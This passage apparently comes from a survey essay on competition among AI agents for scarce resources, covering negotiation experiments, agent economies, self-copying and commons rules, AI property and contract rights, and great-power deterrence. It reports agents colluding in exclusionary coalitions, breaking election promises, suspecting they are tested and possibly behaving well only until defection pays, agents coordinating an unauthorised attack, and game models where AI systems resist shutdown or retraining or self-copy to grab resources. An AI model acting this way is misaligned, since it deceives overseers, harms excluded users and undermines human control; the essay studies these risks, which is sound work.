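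Letting the models reason at length raised the number of successful groups in the harshest version from one to 11. All 11 succeeded by reducing their membership, which counts as success under Rehm's measure because nobody starved. More reasoning helped these groups save the lake, but in the runs that lasted, no more than about 2.2 agents remained on average, when the lake could have fed four.

Groups given a treasury of 100 units also succeeded 11 times, and ten of the successful groups kept all five members. The treasury let agents compensate each other instead of choosing a victim, which Fearon suggested as a way to settle disputes over prizes that cannot be divided. A carefully managed lake would fall short by at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game. The treasury was therefore large enough to save every group, but the other 29 failed.

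### Coding agents that share one machine

In early negotiation experiments, bargaining was the whole task. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), models traded resources or divided money. GPT-4 won the trading game more often than Claude 2.1 when each played second, but its average payoff was lower, at 1.38 against 2.45. It may have given away too much of what it had plenty of to get what it lacked. In some of the games over money, neither side got anything, especially when the second player was a GPT model.

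Agents with work to do may behave differently, because they have other goals and will meet the same rivals again. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents rebuild separate programs on one shared machine. Each agent has its program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, so it has to run the copy to find out what the program does. In the basic version, each agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for bidding, and works through up to four tasks in a row.

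When an agent needs the machine, it states which place in the queue it wants, how long it wants to use the machine, and how much it will pay. It can then send private messages to competing agents. Each agent submits a ballot ranking all the competitors, including itself, and a scheduler turns the ballots into a queue. Time spent waiting in the queue counts towards the deadline, but time spent negotiating doesn't. Because the length of each booking is limited, the agents have to bargain repeatedly.

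Kumar and colleagues told the agents to base the order mainly on the bids. Some agents added their own rules. For example, two agents with equal bids might agree that one would go first now and the other at the next tie. One agent that later honoured such a deal wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another group settled ties by task number, because every agent could apply that rule without further discussion. In one round, the highest bidder gave up first place to a rival that needed 175 seconds and had 175.7 seconds left before its deadline.

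Kumar and colleagues call such a rule or promise an emergent institution if the agents devise it themselves and it continues to affect who gets the machine. They defined 21 categories of behaviour and used AI judges to classify more than 1,500 trajectories (records of what the agents did). The table shows how often each model displayed six of these behaviours during one task, as a percentage of negotiating rounds. Some rounds count in more than one column, and a dash means the judges recorded no instances of that behaviour.

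| Model | Returning favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting reputation | Coalitions that exclude others | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 2 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | – | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | – | – | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | – | – | 14 |
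| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | – | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | – | – | – | – | 15 |

Every model sometimes let the shortest job go first, which is a standard scheduling rule. Favours, coalitions and concern for reputation appeared almost entirely in the four newest large models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model from a cheaper class, formed no such relationships even when Kumar and colleagues let it reason for longer. Size alone does not explain the pattern. Kimi K3 is more than twice as large as Kimi K2.6 and behaves very differently, but Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), more than either GLM model.

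Agents also need to remember earlier rounds, since there is little point in doing a favour for an agent that won't remember it. Without this memory, GLM-5.3 stopped returning favours and forming coalitions altogether.

Rules can also reduce the effort of bargaining. When agents could revise their bids during the talks, the share of cases in which they made or cited a rule rose from 33 per cent in the first task to 73 per cent in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48 to 37 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents turned to rules they had already agreed on to avoid more haggling over every slot.

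Some relationships harmed outsiders. In 6 per cent of GLM-5.2's rounds, a coalition favoured one of its members over an agent with a similar claim. Kumar and colleagues compare agreements to take turns with bid rotation, in which companies secretly decide who will win each auction. They also worry that cheaper agents may be unable to join coalitions, which would put their users at a disadvantage. Even under a fair deal, an agent's owner may lose a good slot because of a promise the owner never approved.

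The relationships often broke down later in a run. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the typical winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. The experiment may have encouraged this, because the reports agents wrote after each task pushed them to drop any strategy that had not completed the task. No model completed anything in the first task, so cooperation would have looked like a failed strategy, like every other strategy they tried.

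Kumar and colleagues also gave one agent 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent won 45 per cent of the rounds it entered while it still had most of its money, but 11 per cent once it had spent more than two thirds. The advantage was larger and lasted longer with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose richer agent won 84 per cent of rounds with most of its money left and 53 per cent when it had little.

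Kumar and colleagues admit that they have not established whether the agents' rules improve outcomes. To find out, researchers would need to measure missed deadlines, task progress and each agent's time on the machine, and compare the results with those of a central scheduler. The distribution of first places gives some indication of fairness. The most successful of the five agents took 25 per cent of first places with GLM-5.3, 28 per cent with Kimi K3 and 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 20 per cent under an even split. Groups that made many deals therefore shared first place about as evenly as a group that made none, though the deals may have affected how long each agent had the machine.

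The percentages for each behaviour also depend on three AI judges, one of which, GPT-5.6 Luna, was itself being tested. Most of the further experiments, including the one on memory, used only one or two models.

Agents have made similar rules outside planned experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Kumar and colleagues note that those agents invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files and pressed one another to keep commitments.

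### Does greater intelligence cause overload?

Agents in separate devices may have to decide at the same moment, without communicating, whether to use a shared resource such as a charging point or a radio channel. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) simulated seven such agents sharing a resource that only C of them could use at once. If more than C tried, the system overloaded. An agent won a round if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there was an overload.

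Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. The more sophisticated groups combined different language models, learned from their results, or formed "tribes" of agents with similar habits. The simplest group overloaded least when C was less than about half the number of agents, while groups that combined different models with learning did best when C was larger. Tribes limited how many agents moved together, which reduced overload under scarcity, by 12 percentage points when C was 2, but they increased it slightly when resources were plentiful.

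This experiment can't support the claim in the title. The models have between 124 and 410 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than two trillion. Each one predicts the next number in a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, without reasoning about the resource. A separate program, which is given C, turns the prediction into a chance of trying. Johnson also programmed the rules for joining and leaving tribes, and accepts that agents might not form such groups by themselves. The five levels differ in variety, learning and grouping, but none uses a more intelligent model.

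The simplest group had a large advantage too. Each of its agents tries to use the resource with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so average demand equals capacity. With two places and seven agents, they overload the system in 32 per cent of rounds. Agents that tossed fair coins would be just as simple but would overload it in 77 per cent. The group does better because its designer used the scarcity of the resource to set the probability. The overload rate also doesn't measure unused capacity, and these agents leave at least one of the two places empty in 36 per cent of rounds.

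Johnson reports that some individuals "profit" from scarcity. With one place for seven agents, the system with tribes overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, but one type of agent won in 84 per cent. An agent can win during an overload only by staying away, so in at least 75 per cent of rounds these agents won without getting the resource.

Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* cites Mori and Johnson (2026) for evidence about larger models. In their main comparison, four agents compete for two places and know both numbers. Larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, while smaller ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents that decided by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31 per cent.

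Mori and Johnson warn that other differences between the runs, such as the personalities they assigned to the agents, may explain part of the gap. With three agents and one place, a group told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, compared with 89 per cent for a group told to be optimistic.

Two of Mori and Johnson's results are also hard to reconcile. Four agents can overload two places only if at least three of them try, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent means that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its runs with four large models in a cluster that averages only 21 per cent. Unless these figures come from different runs, at least one must be wrong.

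*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) reported the opposite mistake in an earlier test. GPT-4 scored badly in a similar game because it stayed away too often, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than a smaller version for the same reason. So it is doubtful that more capable models generally take too much.

Mori and Johnson's underlying concern is still reasonable, because agents that reason alike from the same history may all try to use a resource at once, or all stay away. Mori and Johnson suggest adding some randomness to each agent's final choice. Taking turns is a better option for agents that can communicate.

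### Work, loans and votes

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes a game in which six agents each start with 38 units of energy. An agent uses 3 units a day to keep running and 0.08 for every call to its language model, and it stops permanently when it runs out. Agents can earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day. They can also talk, hold elections and give each other energy, but nobody tells them to trade or help.

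In a trial without puzzles, no agent gave energy to another. In the 12 main runs with puzzles, agents based on GPT and DeepSeek models made 86 transfers and 18 loans. The transfers totaled about a seventh of the energy the agents earned. In 32 cases, an agent could meet the next daily charge only because of a transfer.

These agents were short of energy mainly because they solved few puzzles. Each day's three puzzles were worth 70 units in total, and the six agents needed 18 units a day plus the energy their calls used. But they solved only about five puzzles per run. More capable agents could have had plenty of energy, though six of them would still have had to share three puzzles a day.

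In half of the main runs, an elected leader assigned the puzzles. In the rest, the election winner had only a title, and the system assigned puzzles at random. Leaders with real power gave themselves more work, and inequality rose by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. But fewer days passed with no puzzles assigned, and the longest period an agent went without one fell by an average of 1.5 days.

As Powell would expect, candidates could break their election promises once they had won. One candidate offered a voter one of the three puzzles and the first choice of category, won the election, and gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking its promise.

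Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no effect. There was only one transfer, compared with 41 in four similar worlds where energy mattered. Agents still competed for the puzzles. They made 36 promises of access to puzzles and in five cases exchanged a vote for one. The longest period without a puzzle rose by almost four days.

Without the threat of running out, the agents therefore almost entirely stopped helping each other but still competed over a fixed number of opportunities. That fixed number is a small example of the scarcity that Hirsch expected to persist despite economic growth. The agents may also have assumed that the point of the game was to solve puzzles.

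### Larger groups and lasting goals

A far more capable agent with a lasting goal might behave very differently from the agents in these experiments. Their goals came mostly from short instructions, and small changes in wording had large effects. In one of Rehm's tests, a single sentence raised the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. The average result of such a test may therefore reflect the wording more than the model's preferences. An agent that had pursued the same goal for years would probably be harder to sway.

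The groups were also small, with three to seven agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction between language models can strengthen their biases, create new ones or overturn their individual preferences. These effects do not grow in proportion to group size, so a result for five agents may not hold for fifty. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system is a full society of AI agents, because none combines independent goals, shared rules, autonomy and a large population that interacts over a long time.

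Agents in these experiments could not copy themselves, build weapons or make permanent changes to the balance of power. Kumar and colleagues' richer agent came closest, but it had only 500 extra credits. We can therefore learn little from the results about the wars Powell describes, in which one side attacks because it expects to be much weaker later. Researchers could test his theory by letting one agent's share of the machine grow steadily and watching whether the others break their agreements before they lose the power to enforce them.

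Experiments can still show which failures are likely to become less common as models improve. GovSim's weaker models emptied the lake because they did not work out what would happen next, and better reasoning should help with that. Rehm's agents faced a harder problem when somebody had to leave. More reasoning made them more willing to expel members but did not lead them to agree on a way to keep as many as the lake could support.

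Capable models may also recognise that they are in a test. GLM-5.3 sometimes suspected this when its deadline had reached exactly zero and it had no useful bid left to make. An agent with a lasting goal could also behave well to build a reputation that would be useful later, when more was at stake. Opus 5 tried to protect its reputation in 30 per cent of rounds. Keeping promises in such a test would therefore not distinguish an honest agent from one that was waiting until breaking a promise was worthwhile.

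## Property, markets, shared rules and law among many agents

A working legal system settles who owns what, enforces contracts and punishes theft, so agents with opposed goals can compete for scarce things without fighting over them. An agent that keeps its promises only until it benefits from breaking them is less dangerous if a court can make it pay damages. Agents still need some rule for allocating scarce things, and any rule leaves some agent with less than it would have had under another.

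### Auctions and unequal budgets

An auction can direct a scarce resource to whoever gains most from it, which a queue or a lottery can't reliably do. But agents can bid only what they have. Suppose A values an hour on a shared machine at 10 and has 4 to spend, while B values the hour at 6 and has 9. If the price rises until one of them drops out, A stops at 4 and B gets the hour for slightly more. The hour then produces 6 in value instead of 10. A bank might lend A enough to win if the 10 were money A would earn by using the machine, but it wouldn't if the 10 only reflected how much A's user cared about the result.

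In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose auctions with equal budgets for a future in which AI agents trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They expect this economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers blame on automated trading. A separate currency for AI agents might help contain such a crash. It would also let the designers give every user the same starting amount, which the users' agents could spend on computing power, datasets or priority in a queue.

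The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division of resources by an "envy test". A division passes if nobody would swap their purchases and unspent money for somebody else's. Equal budgets easily produce a division that passes when the goods come in small units. Suppose everyone has 100 tokens, an hour of computing costs 5 and a dataset costs 20. If Ana buys 20 hours and Ben buys five datasets, Ben has no reason to envy Ana, because he could have bought the 20 hours himself.

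The test can fail when there is only one prize. If Ana and Ben have 4 tokens each and both value a single slot at 10 or more, both bid 4 and a coin toss decides. The loser still has 4 tokens but would much rather have the slot. Equal budgets therefore do little to settle contests over positional goods such as first place or the best location.

Equal budgets are also hard to maintain. If users can sell tokens for dollars, rich users will buy them from poor ones. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop trades that both sides want. Tomašev and colleagues would regulate the exchange of tokens for ordinary money. They accept that more capable agents may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and cite early studies in which such agents negotiated better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to have their preferences counted.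 The richest users would lose the most from equal budgets, so they would have a reason to buy their own machines and stay out of the auction.

### Sharing a commons with agents that copy themselves

Some resources are hard to divide and sell. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. She identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. However, she studied groups of people, which cannot double in size overnight as a population of AI agents could.

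| Ostrom's principle | If users can copy themselves |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | The list of users means little unless the group can tell a newcomer from a copy |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in line with contributions | Works if shares follow contributions, but not if they follow the number of users |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | With one vote each, an agent can create its own majority |
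| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Copies can vouch for one another |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences | An offender can retire the copy with a bad record and start a new one |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Still works, unless one agent floods the system with complaints |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Still works |
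| Large systems consist of several layers of smaller groups | A group may split in two to gain seats at the next level |

Suppose ten agents share 100 units of computing power equally, so each gets 10. One of them then makes nine copies of itself. There are now 19 agents with about 5.3 units each, and the original and its copies hold 10 of the 19 shares, or almost 53 units. They also have a majority of the votes, so the others can't change the rule.

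The other nine would do better to start copying too. If each copy takes 1 unit to make, the agents stop when each has made eight copies, because one more would bring its family only 0.99 units. Each family then receives 10 units, as it did at the start, but has used 8 of them on copies. Reducing the resources needed per copy doesn't help, because at a tenth of a unit per copy, each agent would make 89 copies and use 8.9 units.

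One remedy is to verify who is behind each account. Tomašev and colleagues describe "proof of personhood", a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. BrightID checks a person's connections to people it has already verified, while Worldcoin scans the person's iris. Either method could stop one person from collecting a hundred allowances, if it resists fraud and people accept the loss of privacy. But these methods wouldn't work for an AI system that claims its own share. A registry could look for identical copies of the system, but a small change to one copy would give it a different digital fingerprint.

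Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest treating copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Under that rule, the copier's family would get one share of 10 units and one vote. But copies may develop different goals over time, and a family that wanted more shares would have an incentive to claim that its members' goals differed.

Tying shares to owners is simpler. If each of the original ten owners keeps a fixed 10 units, an owner who makes nine copies can give itself and each copy 1 unit without reducing anyone else's share. Secret copies have no claim on the resource, so the group also doesn't need to hunt for them. *Governing the Commons* describes a rule of this kind in the Swiss village of Törbel, where from 1517 a citizen could send only as many cows to the common pasture as he could feed through the winter.

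This remedy requires clear ownership, which may be lacking when an AI system operates by itself. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) warns that people neglect or overuse property with no clear owner, and that such property encourages fraud and is hard to borrow against. The article favours assigning an autonomous AI to its "Parent", roughly the party it came from.

Such a rule may be very bad for the copies. Each starts with a tenth of a share or nothing, which matters if it is conscious or wants different things from its owner. The law could require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough for its upkeep first, which would protect the copy without reducing other users' shares.

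A direct limit on copying would also stop the race, but it would prevent many harmless copies, such as a hundred assistants that work for a day and then shut down. Enforcing it would require inspectors wherever there was suitable hardware. A limit makes more sense if the danger comes from the number of copies itself, for instance because they could fight or vote together.

### Delegates that haggle over everyday nuisances

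Krier hopes AI delegates will lower transaction costs enough for people to settle everyday nuisances, such as fumes and noise, through the private bargains Coase described. In one example, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery truck wants to use. The family's delegate asks for a "clean air fee", and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents clear the road for her without charge.

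An agreement that needs everyone's consent is harder to reach, because one person can hold out for a huge payment. Krier suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer form a bargaining club. Each homeowner would privately state the least they would accept, and software would turn these figures into a single offer. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating, because everyone would receive the same price and an inflated claim might make the deal fail.

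Cheap software doesn't remove the conflict between honesty and efficiency that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $100,000 in total. If the highest claim sets the price for all three, honest claims get each owner $30,000, but the third owner could raise that to $33,000 by claiming $33,000. The club could remove this temptation by fixing the price before anyone states a figure, say at $33,000 each. But if the third owner really needed $60,000, the deal would then fail, even though the owners' minimums add up to only $90,000.

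Krier would also tax people on the price they claim. With a 1 per cent annual tax, an owner who demanded $10 million to leave would owe $100,000 a year, which would discourage most bluffs. The tax would also hurt an elderly owner so attached to her home that she truly would not leave for less than $2 million, because she would owe $20,000 a year.

People with little to offer face a more basic problem. Suppose truck fumes do the same medical harm on two streets, but families on the rich street would pay $10 to avoid a truck and families on the poor street could afford only $1. If truckers have the right to pass, the rich families pay them to take the poor street instead. If residents have the right to clean air, the poor families may sell it for a few dollars because they need the cash. The fumes could end up on the poor street under either rule, but the families there are paid only under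 the second.

Krier acknowledges this with a similar example, a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory. He would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and let people decide some community matters by equal votes instead of payment. He also proposes "agent vouchers", modelled on school vouchers, so everybody can afford a good delegate. Vouchers would stop a poor family from losing through bad negotiation, but they would not give the family more to bargain with. A general allowance of money or computing power would help more.

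He argues that good delegates will become cheap and common, as phones have, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. A reader on the Cosmos Institute site replied that AI agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do, and that the rich will own the best ones. The studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite support the reader's view, at least while capable agents cost much more to run than weak ones. The reader also worried that a powerful agent could cheat the payment system or bribe the officials who enforce it.

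Another reader pointed out that some of the effort involved in bargaining is useful. If applying for a job takes an evening, an application shows real interest. Once AI can send a thousand tailored applications, employers learn almost nothing from receiving one. A third reader expected larger institutions to be needed as intermediaries, because sellers may not find it worthwhile to negotiate with every customer's agent.

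Large publishers can afford to negotiate copyright licenses with AI companies, but individual writers seldom can. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) count about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. They propose that AI agents negotiate permission, credit and payment for individual writers.

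Individual writers might still earn very little even if delegates can bargain for them cheaply. Suppose a million books together are worth $1 billion to an AI developer, but removing any one of them would lower the value of its model by only $10. A writer who bargains alone can get at most $10. If all million writers insist on selling as a group, they could ask for up to $1,000 each. Krier hopes for such coalitions among residents near a polluting factory, but sellers who agree on a price can also form a cartel. Jurcys and Fenwick expect collusion, miscoordination and conflict, among other failures, when agents bargain, so they would combine ordinary law with technical safeguards and an institution that supervises the whole market.

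The law also has to decide whether AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work. A bill in the United States Senate would make them liable unless they first get explicit consent from the copyright owners. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the White House took a different position in March 2026. It described training as fair use, which needs no consent, but left the matter to the courts and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing. If training counts as fair use, writers' delegates will have much less to sell, however well they negotiate.

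### Contracts with AI systems themselves

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which most American states have adopted, two programs can form a contract between the parties they act for, even if no person has read the terms. The programs themselves gain no rights under the contract. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that the law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that cannot own assets. It suggests that a limited authority to spend someone else's money may be the most that current law can reasonably offer them.

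Once AI systems match people across most valuable work, Salib and Goldstein would go much further and let these systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their aim is to protect people, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

The first game is between people and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. For people, "attacking" includes shutting a system down or retraining it. For AI systems, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the payoff to people.

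| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people towards this outcome. An AI company owns everything its system produces, and it would replace a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The company gets the benefit, while everybody shares the risk that the old system will fight back.

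In their view, a legal right not to be shut down would do little to help. People would give up something valuable with every protection they granted, so AI systems would expect them to withdraw the right later. If AI systems were growing stronger, people would also have a reason to attack while they still could.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In another of their games, a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they trade and both keep the deal. Without a court, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so nobody risks trading. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, each gets 2 when one of them cheats, so both do better by keeping the deal.

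People and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it. But they could make billions of smaller deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a disease, and a court could handle a dispute over any one of them. Salib and Goldstein argue that together these deals would make peace worth far more than conquest.

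The payoffs above show how much trade this would take. As an illustration, suppose that future trade is worth an extra G to each side, but only if neither attacks. Peace then pays 3,000 + G. A side does better by keeping the peace if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than

1,000 / (G − 1,000).

| Value of future trade to each side (G) | Confidence in the other side needed for peace |
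|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | Peace is never the better choice |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 20% |
| 11,000 | 10% |
| 101,000 | 1% |

Large-scale trade can therefore keep the peace between sides that barely trust each other. But a side that is certain the other will attack will still attack first, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Trade must also start early enough for both sides to expect these gains.

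Salib and Goldstein claim that rights that benefit both sides avoid the danger of a shift in power. This is true only if the weaker side can keep its share of the gains. In the earlier example of ten yearly prizes, B attacked because it expected 3.9 from war and at most 2.0 from peace. Trade worth about 0.2 a year to B would be enough to prevent the attack. But once A was stronger, it could threaten war unless B handed over most of those gains, and B would foresee this.

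The model treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. A world of many agents complicates this. Salib and Goldstein think the two-player picture may be accurate at first, since the first such system might be the only one that mattered, even if it ran as millions of copies. With many independent AI systems, an attacker might lose its trade with everyone else, which would strengthen the peace. But several AI systems could also attack people together and keep trading among themselves, losing only their trade with people.

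AI companies would lose the most immediately, because they would no longer own everything their systems earned. They might respond by investing less in such systems or by trying to keep them just below the level of ability that would bring legal rights.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights, under which an AI system would have inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. According to the paper, this would protect AI systems from one another as well as from people, so none would need to seize control to be safe. But if every copy had this right, a system could gain more computing power by copying itself. To prevent this, the right would have to belong to a family of copies, or each copy would have to come with its own funding.

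### If AI systems came to own most of the wealth

An AI system that can own property can also save, invest and grow rich. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* objects that this would create a new class of economic actor whose interests may conflict with human welfare. AI systems could work day and night, spend little and never die, so even honest trade might leave them with nearly all the wealth.

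Salib and Goldstein respond to the part of this worry that concerns work. They expect people to remain better than AI at some valuable activities for a while. Even after that, people may have a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less than an AI system would to do a particular job. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or repair 10 machines in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or repair 5 machines. The AI system gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up a fifth of a design. If the AI system trades 2 designs for each repair, the person gets 10 designs for an hour's work instead of 1. The AI system gets five repairs for 10 designs instead of giving up 50 to do them itself.

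Both can therefore gain from trade, but people might still not earn enough to live on. If renting the AI system cost $1 an hour, nobody would pay a person more than 10 cents a repair, or 50 cents an hour. Human wages would hold up only if AI systems stayed expensive to rent, so a lasting shortage of computing power would help human workers.

Comparative advantage also doesn't show that trade is better for the AI system than theft. If the land and energy that support one person could run another AI system instead, the owner would get 10 repairs an hour from them instead of 5. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) replies that people can refuse to produce. If a superintelligence wants zinc and keeps stealing it, miners will stop digging, so a reasonably patient superintelligence would do better to pay them. This protects people only while a superintelligence couldn't mine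 more zinc than they do with the same resources. The paper accepts that people do best when they can enforce their own rules.

Salib and Goldstein also see property and contract rights as the foundation for legal duties on AI systems. They point out that further penalties can hardly deter a system that already expects people to shut it down. A system with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it and governments could tax it.

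The tax might have to be heavy. Suppose the accumulators in the earlier example, who reinvest everything, were AI systems, and capital earned 30 per cent a year. AI-owned wealth would grow by 30 per cent a year and human wealth, after spending, by 12 per cent. To keep the AI systems' share from rising, a government would have to take about 14 per cent of their wealth every year and spend it. People who saved as much as the AI systems would pull ahead of their neighbours just as fast, so a tax on AI systems alone would not stop wealth from concentrating. The government would also need to introduce the tax early, because owners of most of the world's wealth could buy a great deal of political influence, and the government could collect the tax only while it remained stronger than they were.

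## Treaties, a balance of power or a single authority

Great powers have no government above them, so if the United States and China agreed to share the resources of a future economy, no court could make the stronger one keep its word. Moorhouse calculated that an even split might be worth far more to both than a race, but they would need some other reason to respect it.

### Growing in step

In his essay for Forethought on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests replacing one huge promise with many small ones. Each power would grow in proportion to the other, watch it, and retaliate if it took more than its share. He says this works only if each side can see the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

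Suppose two powers each receive 5 units a year. One takes an extra unit, and the other notices and withholds 2 units the following year. The cheater then loses more than it gains, as long as it values a unit next year at more than half a unit now. But if inspectors catch only one breach in four, the average penalty falls to half a unit and cheating becomes worthwhile. To deter it, the victim would have to withhold more than 4 units for each breach caught.

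Inspectors also have to keep up with growth. Suppose a power secretly gains 10 per cent on its rival in each round of investment. If a round takes a year, inspectors who visit annually will find a 10 per cent lead. If AI shortens a round to a month, they will find that the cheat has about three times its rival's resources.

Retaliation can't deter a breach that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Suppose one power can either share, and get 5 units a year, or try to seize everything, and get 10 units a year if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If its preferences are linear and its chance of success is q, it values the attempt at 10q a year, so it does better by attacking when q exceeds one half. Patience makes no difference, because a patient power gives more weight to the future income from both options. A power with square-root preferences would want a chance of at least 71 per cent.

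Whether a power attacks also depends on its share. A power with linear preferences that receives only 3 of the 10 units would attack if its chance of winning were above 30 per cent. If striking first gives an advantage, there may again be no division that satisfies both powers.

A defeated power may still be able to do damage. If it could reduce the winner's income by L units a year, a power with linear preferences and an even share would attack only if its chance of success exceeded

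5 / (10 − L).

| Yearly damage to the winner (L) | Chance of success needed to attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 or more | Attack never pays |

A power that has already lost may gain nothing by carrying out this threat, so its rival may not believe it. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system addressed this problem by preparing a nuclear counterstrike that could go ahead even if the country's leaders were dead. Moorhouse imagines AI systems that would retaliate less crudely, answering a small breach with a small response. Each power could also let AI systems damage its own assets if that power broke the deal.

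But the other side would have to check that these systems worked as promised, which is as hard as checking any other neural network. A system meant to prevent war by retaliating automatically could also start one if it mistook an accident for a breach.

### Inspections, missile shields and sabotage

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals through the SALT and START treaties and used satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they also agreed to limit their missile defences.

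A missile shield can make it safer to attack. If a shield reduced the damage from retaliation from 5 units a year to 2, an attack that could never have been worthwhile would become so at a 63 per cent chance of success. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable, so that neither would dare to strike first. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

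Drexler instead recommends strong defences and very little offence. Defences threaten nobody if their owner has nothing to attack with, so his plan depends on whether inspectors can find and count offensive weapons. They can count missile silos from space. They could probably find large data centres too, because they use so much electricity, but a better training method might exist only as a few files, which would be harder to find. Moorhouse accepts that a power might secretly gather the technologies it needed to break away.

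In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a strategy based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable its AI projects, starting with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to seek dominance. Forethought presents the strategy as one version of a broader idea, in which each side deliberately leaves the other a way to disable its most dangerous capabilities.

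The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to respond after an attack, but here a state would have to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's system will soon be able to do. Critics also doubt that spies would spot the danger in time, or that sabotage would cause more than a short delay if the rival had copies of its work elsewhere. A state could also act on a false alarm. If it reviewed the evidence every month and had a 1 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to win, it would have a 45 per cent chance of making that mistake at least once within five years. The threat of sabotage might still discourage an open race and give governments a reason to negotiate, but relying on it for decades would be dangerous.

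### Would several powers survive?

A balance of power needs at least two powers to survive the arrival of advanced AI. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between the first AI system capable of seizing power and the next one. They assume that the leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and that the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. The leader ends up as the only power if

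attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the follower is behind. The time a system takes to become powerful drops out of the comparison because it delays both of them equally.

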